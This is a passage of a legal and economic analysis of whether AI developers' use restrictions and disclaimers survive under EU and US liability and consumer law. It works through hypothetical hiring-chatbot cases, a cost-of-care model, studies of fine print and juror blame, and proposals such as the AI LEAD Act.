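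Once the duties apply, they could also affect compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Suppose a developer advertises a chatbot for ranking emergency calls by urgency, a use listed in Annex III, but excludes that use in its terms. If the chatbot breaks the high-risk safety rules and someone dies waiting for an ambulance, the advertisement may help the family establish the defect.

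### Consumer contracts and advertised features

The third set of rules protects consumers, meaning people who buy for purposes outside their trade or profession. The Digital Content Directive (2019/770) applies when a consumer pays for a digital service. It also applies to a free service if the company uses the consumer's personal data for more than providing the service or meeting its legal obligations, so it probably covers many free chatbots.

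Under Article 8 of that Directive, a service must suit the purposes for which people normally use services of its type. It must also have the features and performance that a consumer can reasonably expect, taking into account the company's public statements and particularly its advertising. A company can avoid responsibility for an advertisement if it proves one of three things:

- It did not know about the statement and could not reasonably have known.
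- It had corrected the statement, in a comparable way, before the consumer signed up.
- The statement could not have influenced the consumer's decision.

A clause in the terms is hardly a comparable way to correct a video that millions of people have seen. The company can also tell the consumer specifically that a particular feature falls short of what people would normally expect, but the consumer must accept this expressly and separately, so one click to accept the whole contract would not be enough.

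Pandit and colleagues found that none of the terms of six AI services stated what the service was suitable for. These EU rules partly solve that problem by letting a court consider normal use and advertisements when the contract names no purpose.

The remedies are modest. The consumer can ask the company to make the service match what it promised and, if that fails, get a price reduction or cancel the contract. Compensation for further losses depends on national law. Few people would go to court over a €20 subscription.

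The 1993 Unfair Contract Terms Directive (93/13) can protect consumers from other terms in the contract. A standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights to the consumer's disadvantage. The Directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes those limiting a seller's liability for a consumer's death or injury. A €10 cap on compensation for an injury would be a strong candidate for an unfair term.

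Courts do not assess the fairness of a term that defines the main subject of the contract if it is plain and intelligible. A company might therefore argue that "for entertainment purposes only" describes what it is selling. But that description would not be very plain to a customer who signed up after seeing the product advertised for work, and courts must interpret unclear terms in the consumer's favour.

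### A chatbot advertised for hiring

A hypothetical developer advertises a chatbot with a video in which a manager uploads 200 CVs and receives a list of the five best candidates. In its terms, the developer forbids using the chatbot for hiring. A haulage company subscribes and uses the chatbot as shown in the video. The chatbot ranks applicants with career gaps lower, so Ana, an applicant who spent three years caring for her children, is not invited to an interview.

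Under the draft guidelines, the ban would not keep the chatbot out of the high-risk category. The Commission lists a tool that ranks the "top 5 candidates" as an example of a high-risk system, even if recruiters can overrule it. The developer would have the provider's duties from 2 December 2027. The haulage company would have only a deployer's duties, because it used the chatbot for its advertised purpose and did not change it.

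Ana cannot use the Product Liability Directive, because it does not cover discrimination or lost wages on their own. The developer's terms are not the reason, since she never accepted them. She has a better claim against the haulage company under equality law, which the Court of Justice already applies to recruitment.

The manager who uploaded the CVs might have a product liability claim if, for example, she gave the chatbot access to her own laptop and it permanently deleted her family photographs while sorting the applications. She could claim the cost of recovering them, and the developer could not use its terms to limit that claim. The developer might argue that she was at fault for breaking the ban on using the chatbot for hiring, but a judge is unlikely to blame her for doing what the advertisement showed.

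The haulage company is not a consumer, so it has to rely on ordinary contract law if the chatbot falls short. Jonas, who is looking for a carer for his elderly father, is a consumer. He subscribes after watching the same video, but the chatbot will not compare the applicants because the terms forbid it. Unless he separately accepted that limit, he can demand the advertised feature or cancel and get money back.

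Most of these results would change if the developer had excluded hiring in its advertisements as well as its terms.

| Rules | Advertised for hiring but forbidden in the terms | Excluded everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The developer is the provider of a high-risk system | The haulage company becomes the provider, and the developer need not help it |
| Product Liability Directive | The terms cannot limit the manager's claim | The same, but the developer has a better argument that she was at fault |
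| Consumer law | Jonas can demand the advertised feature | Jonas has no right to a feature that nobody offered him |

Real marketing often falls between these two versions. Microsoft's description of Copilot as "AI built to help you get things done" neither promotes nor rules out using it for hiring. A company that used such a slogan and banned that use only in its terms could say it never promoted it. But the Commission wants limits to appear across all materials, so under the draft guidelines the company might still be the provider of a high-risk system.

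## Whether disclaimers weaken the incentive to build safely

A developer that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a financial reason to prevent that harm. A disclaimer can weaken this reason by making injured people less likely to bring or win a claim. How much this matters depends partly on how strongly reputation and regulation already push the developer towards safety, and scholars disagree about that.

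### The model of care

Economists study the developer's choice with a model of care that is central to Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2003). The developer spends *x* on care. An accident would cause harm *h*, and its probability, *p*(*x*), falls as *x* rises. The best level of care for society minimizes the total expected cost, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. It rarely eliminates all risk, because at some point another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm.

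Under strict liability, the company pays for both care and harm, so it chooses the level of care that minimises their combined cost, which is also the best level for society. Under negligence, it pays for the harm only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts set the standard of reasonable care at the best level, the company will meet it, because it would be liable if it spent less and would gain nothing by spending more.

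Both results assume that a liable company pays for all the harm. In practice, some injured people never sue, and others lose in court or settle for less than the harm they suffered. Under strict liability, a company that expects to pay for only part of the harm will add a safeguard only if the safeguard costs less than the company's share of the harm it prevents.

For example, if a developer expects its assistant to cause $10 million of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would reduce this to $4 million, society should want the safeguard because the total cost would fall from $10 million to $6 million. The developer's decision depends on the share of the harm it has to pay for.

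| Share of harm the developer expects to pay | Its cost without the safeguard | Its cost with the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 40% | $4 million | $3.6 million | Yes |
| 30% | $3 million | $3.2 million | No |

The safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $6 million of harm, so a developer saves money by adding it only if it pays for more than one third of the harm. A developer that pays 40% saves $2.4 million in liability, while one that pays 30% saves only $1.8 million. A disclaimer that lowered the developer's share from 90% to 60% would therefore not affect this decision, but a much smaller reduction, from 40% to 30%, would.

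Disclaimers weaken the incentive less when liability is based on fault. If courts would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it also frees the developer from liability for the remaining $4 million of harm. The developer then compares $2 million with its share of the full $10 million, and buys the safeguard if that share is above 20%. Many design-defect claims work similarly, because the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a developer that doubts a court would recognise a new kind of safeguard has less reason to buy one.

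### When some users obey the clause

A use restriction can also prevent harm directly, by persuading people not to use the product for something dangerous. Suppose the developer relies on a clause instead of the safeguard, and a quarter of users heed it and avoid all harm. Expected harm falls to $7.5 million, which is still more than the $6 million total cost with the safeguard and no clause. The clause would lower the total further than the safeguard only if more than 40% of users heeded it. The experiments on AI disclaimers described earlier do not show how many people would do so when their health is at stake.

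If the developer used both, the total cost would be $5 million: $2 million for the safeguard and three-quarters of the remaining $4 million of harm. This is the best result for society, but the developer may not choose it. When a quarter of users heed the clause, the safeguard prevents only $4.5 million of harm. A developer that pays 40% of the harm would save $1.8 million by adding the safeguard, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it leaves it out. In this example, a clause that some people obey makes society worse off, even though it does not change the developer's share.

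These calculations leave out what people lose by obeying the disclaimer. A woman who stops asking a chatbot about her medicines avoids its mistakes but also gives up its correct answers. A safeguard can also block useful answers, and if the $2 million safeguard blocked more than $4 million worth of them, society would be better off without it.

The example also assumes that users who heed the clause face the same risk as everyone else. The people in most danger, such as someone who treats a chatbot as a close friend, may be the least likely to heed it. The model also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. It counts a dollar of harm to an injured user the same as a dollar the developer spends on engineering, although most people would not think the two equally fair.

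### Why a void clause can still discourage claims

Under the Restatement, a liability cap cannot reduce a valid product liability claim for personal injury. But a person who believes the cap is binding may never make the claim.

Discouraging claims can change whether a developer buys a safeguard. If people claim for 60% of the harm and the developer pays two-thirds of what they claim, it pays for 40% of the harm. A clause that discourages a quarter of those claims reduces that share to 30%, at which point the developer in the example stops buying the safeguard even though no court has had to enforce the clause.

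Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, tested how people react when a contract contradicts what the seller told them. In one study, they asked 100 people to imagine that a salesperson had lied about the fees on a car loan and that the buyer had signed the contract without reading it. About half were told that the contract disclosed the fees, and the rest that it didn't mention them. Participants wrote down what they would do, and some gave more than one response.

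| Response | Contract disclosed the fees | Contract was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the situation | 73% | 15% |
| Take legal action | 10% | 57% |
| Complain to the company or take other non-legal action | 8% | 32% |
| Warn others or post bad reviews | 10% | 13% |

The salesperson told the same lie in both versions, so the difference came from the contract. Another of their studies is closer to the case of AI companies' terms. In it, an imaginary phone company advertised a plan called "Unlimited World", then limited it to 1,000 minutes a month in a policy that the customer accepted without reading. The researchers based the example on a case against Skype, in which a California appeals court sided with the customer at an early stage.

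Participants rated how strongly the customer was bound to pay for extra minutes, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the written policy stated a limit, falsely advertising unlimited calls made almost no difference to the average rating, which was 4.90 with the advertisement and 4.83 without it. The average fell to 2.14 when the company promised unlimited calls and the policy contained no limit.

In a study of another loan with hidden fees, 84% of people without legal training expected a court to make the borrower pay, but only 32% thought this was fair. Among students and graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools, 51% expected a court to enforce the fees. A further study found that telling people about laws against deception weakened, but did not remove, their belief that the contract was binding.

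The sums in these studies were small, and people were predicting their own behaviour. Someone with a serious injury is more likely to see a lawyer, who should know that the clause may be void. The Raines and Scott Winters sued OpenAI despite its terms. So void clauses probably discourage mainly people whose losses are too small to interest a lawyer. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers also cite a 1997 study closer to injury claims, in which Dennis Stolle and Andrew Slain found that people were reluctant to bring well-founded lawsuits when their contracts contained legally doubtful disclaimers of tort liability.

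Fewer claims can be a good thing. Shavell points out that the private reasons for suing generally differ from society's, so there can be too many lawsuits as well as too few. But a void disclaimer is a poor way to reduce them, because it discourages people who trust the contract, whether or not their claims have merit.

### How jurors divide the blame

A developer's share also depends on how a jury divides fault. Jurors may think the AI system itself is to blame, but it cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested where that blame goes.

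Researchers recruited 199 people in the United States and gave each two of four imaginary cases. The participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had built and deployed it. The researchers then told them that the AI system could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

In one case, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to an AI system to get feedback. The AI company used the upload as training data. Strangers later extracted long passages, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. Three participants first divided the fault identically, then revised their divisions in different ways.

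| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A, second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | none |
| Participant B, second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | none |
| Participant C, second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | none |

Participant A moved all of the AI system's fault to the company. Participant B kept the other three parties' shares in roughly the same proportions, so some of the fault moved to the victim and the user. Participant C blamed the company less than before, even though the company had built the system. In a state where each defendant pays only for its own fault, the company would owe the author $55,000, $47,000 or $30,000.

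About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case, which gave the researchers 97 judgments in which they could trace the blame. In 71 of them (73%), at least some of it moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure includes people like Participant B. When the researchers counted only shifts beyond proportional rescaling, as with Participant C, they found 26 out of 95 (27%).

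The lower figure is the better measure of a tendency to let the company off, because rescaling may just be the easiest way to make the numbers add up to 100. Even that figure is uncertain, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still available, and some of the changes may have been second thoughts. Participants also decided alone, while jurors deliberate together.

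The study did not vary the companies' terms or warnings, so it can't show how a disclaimer affects a jury. In one case, the AI system told people with kidney conditions to see a doctor before following its diet plan. The victim ignored this advice, added a fast his friend suggested, and damaged his kidneys. Participants gave him 64% of the blame on average, but the researchers wrote the case so that the company's diet plan did not cause the injury.

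In the last stage, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule under which a small change in fault could have a large effect on compensation. Under one such rule, a victim who is at least 50% to blame recovers nothing. An on-screen calculator showed the consequences. One participant reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, which restored his right to compensation, and gave the same explanation as before. But only 10 of 258 judgments crossed the relevant threshold. If a use restriction persuades jurors that a user was mostly at fault, they probably won't change the percentages so that she can recover compensation.

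The researchers suggest joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, the victim can recover everything the defendants owe from any one of them. On Participant C's figures, the author could recover $75,000 from the company if his friend had no money. The rule would strengthen the company's incentive to build safely, but would not help where jurors shift blame to the victim. In discrimination claims over certain automated decisions, courts applying Colorado's 2026 law instead divide fault between developers and deployers according to their relative responsibility.

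### Reputation, regulation and the cost of lawsuits

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that even without liability, companies have reasons to make products safe, because they fear losing customers and often have to obey safety regulations. These pressures are strongest for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators notice when something goes wrong. For these products, liability may add little safety, and it is expensive. For every dollar that injured people receive, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses.

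Legal expenses change the results of the earlier example. Suppose the 30% and 40% shares represent everything the developer spends on claims, including its own lawyers, and half of this money covers both sides' legal costs. Compensation moves a loss from one party to another, so it adds no cost to society.

| Developer's share | Harm | Cost of safeguard | Legal costs | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
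| 0% | $10 million | None | None | $10 million |
| 30% | $10 million | None | $1.5 million | $11.5 million |
| 40% | $4 million | $2 million | $0.8 million | $6.8 million |

Weak liability can therefore be worse than none, at least before counting the value of compensation, because society pays for the lawsuits and gets no safeguard. This supports the sceptics' case, but it is also a reason to worry about disclaimers, because a clause that discourages some claims without stopping them all could turn the third result into the second.

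Polinsky and Shavell's evidence comes mainly from studies of three products. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on product liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate did not fall any faster. Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham studied cars and found that liability had no measurable effect on deaths.

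Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that aircraft and vaccines are unusual. Aircraft makers have to prevent crashes regardless of liability law, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs. A chatbot developer can adjust its product in many more ways. The studies also compared stricter liability with ordinary negligence, and none examined how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all.

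Both sides also rely on Graham's case studies, including one on the Jeep CJ's roll bar. He concluded that none of the safety improvements required liability, because other pressures would eventually have produced them. But he also found that liability contributed to most of the improvements and sometimes made them happen sooner. In the earlier example, if the $10 million is one year's harm, adding the safeguard a year late would allow another $6 million of harm.

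Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study based on interviews with executives of large companies. It found that product liability influenced the companies' design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although it often gave them no clear direction about what to change. Executives may not describe their own motives reliably, but those interviewed were the people who made the decisions. Polinsky and Shavell maintained in their reply, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, that the costs of product liability probably exceed the benefits for many products.

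Parts of both arguments apply to chatbots. ChatGPT is widely used, and the press reports its failures. But Polinsky and Shavell accept that market pressure may fail when harm is infrequent or hard to trace to the product. A chatbot's mistakes happen in private conversations, and a family may not discover them until it reads the logs. Lawsuits have also produced much of the publicity about these cases, so the pressure from reputation depends partly on liability. No US agency certifies general-purpose chatbots the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft.

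Liability may also do less to discourage use of a free chatbot, which has no price to reflect its risk. When customers underestimate a product's danger, liability can help by raising its price. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a widget costs $10 to make and causes an average of $1 of harm. Liability raises its price to $11, so people who value it at less than its full cost don't buy it.

In the fine-print study, far fewer people said they would complain to the company when the contract disclosed the fees, but almost the same share said they would damage its reputation. A clause might therefore reduce the complaints that reach a company's staff without preventing bad publicity.

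Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that the case for relying on reputation is weakest when a product injures a stranger, because the victim was never a customer. Disclaimers also weaken the incentive to build safely least in these cases, because the stranger has not accepted the developer's terms.

Developers also argue against heavier liability by saying that honest statements about a product's limits help users, so the law should not punish a company for making them. This argument justifies accurate warnings but not liability caps.

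Liability may also lead companies to withdraw useful products. Congress created a special compensation scheme for vaccine injuries partly because it feared lawsuits would make vaccines scarce or expensive. A later study of small aircraft found that strict liability had increased the accident rate, because fewer people bought new planes and more flew old ones. If a careful developer stopped offering health advice because of liability, some of its users might turn to a worse chatbot.

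Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, concluded in 2013 that economic theory can only predict the incentives that product liability creates, and that judging its overall value reliably requires evidence.

### Whether AI developers have responded

The AI cases described earlier provide only weak evidence about incentives. OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers a year after the Raines sued, amid much bad publicity. The lawsuits may have contributed, but the timing does not show that OpenAI would have acted differently without them.

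OpenAI reworded its rule on professional advice without changing its product. But most of the rule was already in place, so there was little reason to expect a new safeguard. The case also doesn't show that OpenAI would have built one if it had been unable to rely on its terms.

Tesla's response to the California DMV is better evidence that companies respond to the specific incentives a rule creates. The DMV objected to misleading names but did not require a geofence, and Tesla changed its marketing.

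The coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco could produce more direct evidence. An internal document would confirm the model's main prediction if it showed that a developer had compared the cost of a safeguard with the claims it expected to pay, and had relied on its terms to reduce those claims. Evidence that engineers chose safeguards without considering liability would count against the prediction.

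### Banning the clauses

The *AI LEAD Act* is a U.S. Senate bill that would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. An undated page on the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk still lists it as "Introduced". The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

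Section 201 would prohibit any term that waives a person's rights or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm from an AI system, and make such terms unenforceable. It would cover standard terms and developers' contracts with deployers. The prohibition is less absolute than the EU's bar on excluding liability, because a court could still uphold a limit it considered reasonable.

Even if a clause were unenforceable, people might go on believing it, which is the problem the fine-print study found. But the bill would also let state attorneys general and individuals sue a company for including a prohibited term, and let the US Attorney General seek civil penalties. A developer now loses little by including a void clause that discourages some claims. A realistic chance of a penalty would give it a reason to delete the clause.

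Other parts of the bill would increase the developer's expected share more directly. They would settle whether AI systems are products, allow claims for purely financial losses, and make developers strictly liable for defects that made a product unreasonably dangerous under foreseeable misuse. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, quotes Durbin as saying that the bill "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

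The bill is weaker on use restrictions. It would make deployers liable if they intentionally used a system contrary to its intended use, and it defines deployers broadly enough to include people who use AI for themselves. If the developer did not specify an intended use, a court would infer one from the product's target market and distribution. The bill does not cover cases where the terms name one use and the advertisements promote another. A developer might therefore state a narrow purpose in its terms and argue that anyone who relied on its advertising should share the liability. Congress could prevent this by requiring courts to consider advertisements in every case.

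Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes another Senate proposal that would make such terms unenforceable. The proposal would also add a duty of care for chatbots and treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act.

### Making developers enforce their own limits

A legislature could also require developers to build their stated limits into the software. A developer whose terms ruled out hiring, for example, would have to train its chatbot to refuse to rank job applicants. In the model, this rule would work even if nobody sued, because the developer would have to add the safeguard regardless of what share of the harm it expected to pay for.

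The rule would be especially effective against contradictory marketing. If a developer advertised a chatbot for hiring but forbade that use in the terms, the software would have to refuse the advertised task, so the developer would need to drop either the advertisement or the restriction.

Many developers would presumably drop the restriction. Users might then have less information, but developers could no longer argue that users had broken their rules. The legislature could keep useful cautions in the terms by applying the duty only to prohibited uses, not to general advice such as checking an answer.

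Enforcement would still be difficult where the software cannot easily detect the forbidden use. A request to rank CVs is probably easy to detect, but a developer that tried to block requests for a diagnosis might also block general health information. The rule is therefore better suited to clear prohibitions than to a broad ban on medical advice.

### Shields for published safety plans

A third option is to protect developers from lawsuits if they publish a safety plan and follow it. This would give them more certainty and could save legal costs. But developers who complied would pay for none of the harm, so safety would depend almost entirely on what the plan required.

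If an independent body decided that the $2 million safeguard belonged in the plan, the shield could work as well as a negligence rule, because the developer would buy the safeguard to avoid liability. But if developers wrote their own plans, they could leave the safeguard out and keep the protection. They would also have little reason to respond to dangers they discovered after publication, unless the shield required them to update the plan.

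Under the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, courts could consider a developer's compliance with safety laws as evidence that its product was not defective, but compliance would not guarantee that the developer would win. If the developer broke a safety rule, courts would treat the product as defective with respect to the risk the rule addressed. Courts could give a published safety plan similar weight, which would reward a good plan without protecting a developer that ignored an obvious danger.

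A legislature that wanted a complete shield could combine it with a compensation fund, as Congress did for vaccines, so that injured people would receive money without having to prove a defect. But the fund would restore developers' incentive to build safely only if each developer's contributions rose with the harm its products caused. If every developer paid the same fee, one that left out the safeguard would still save $2 million.
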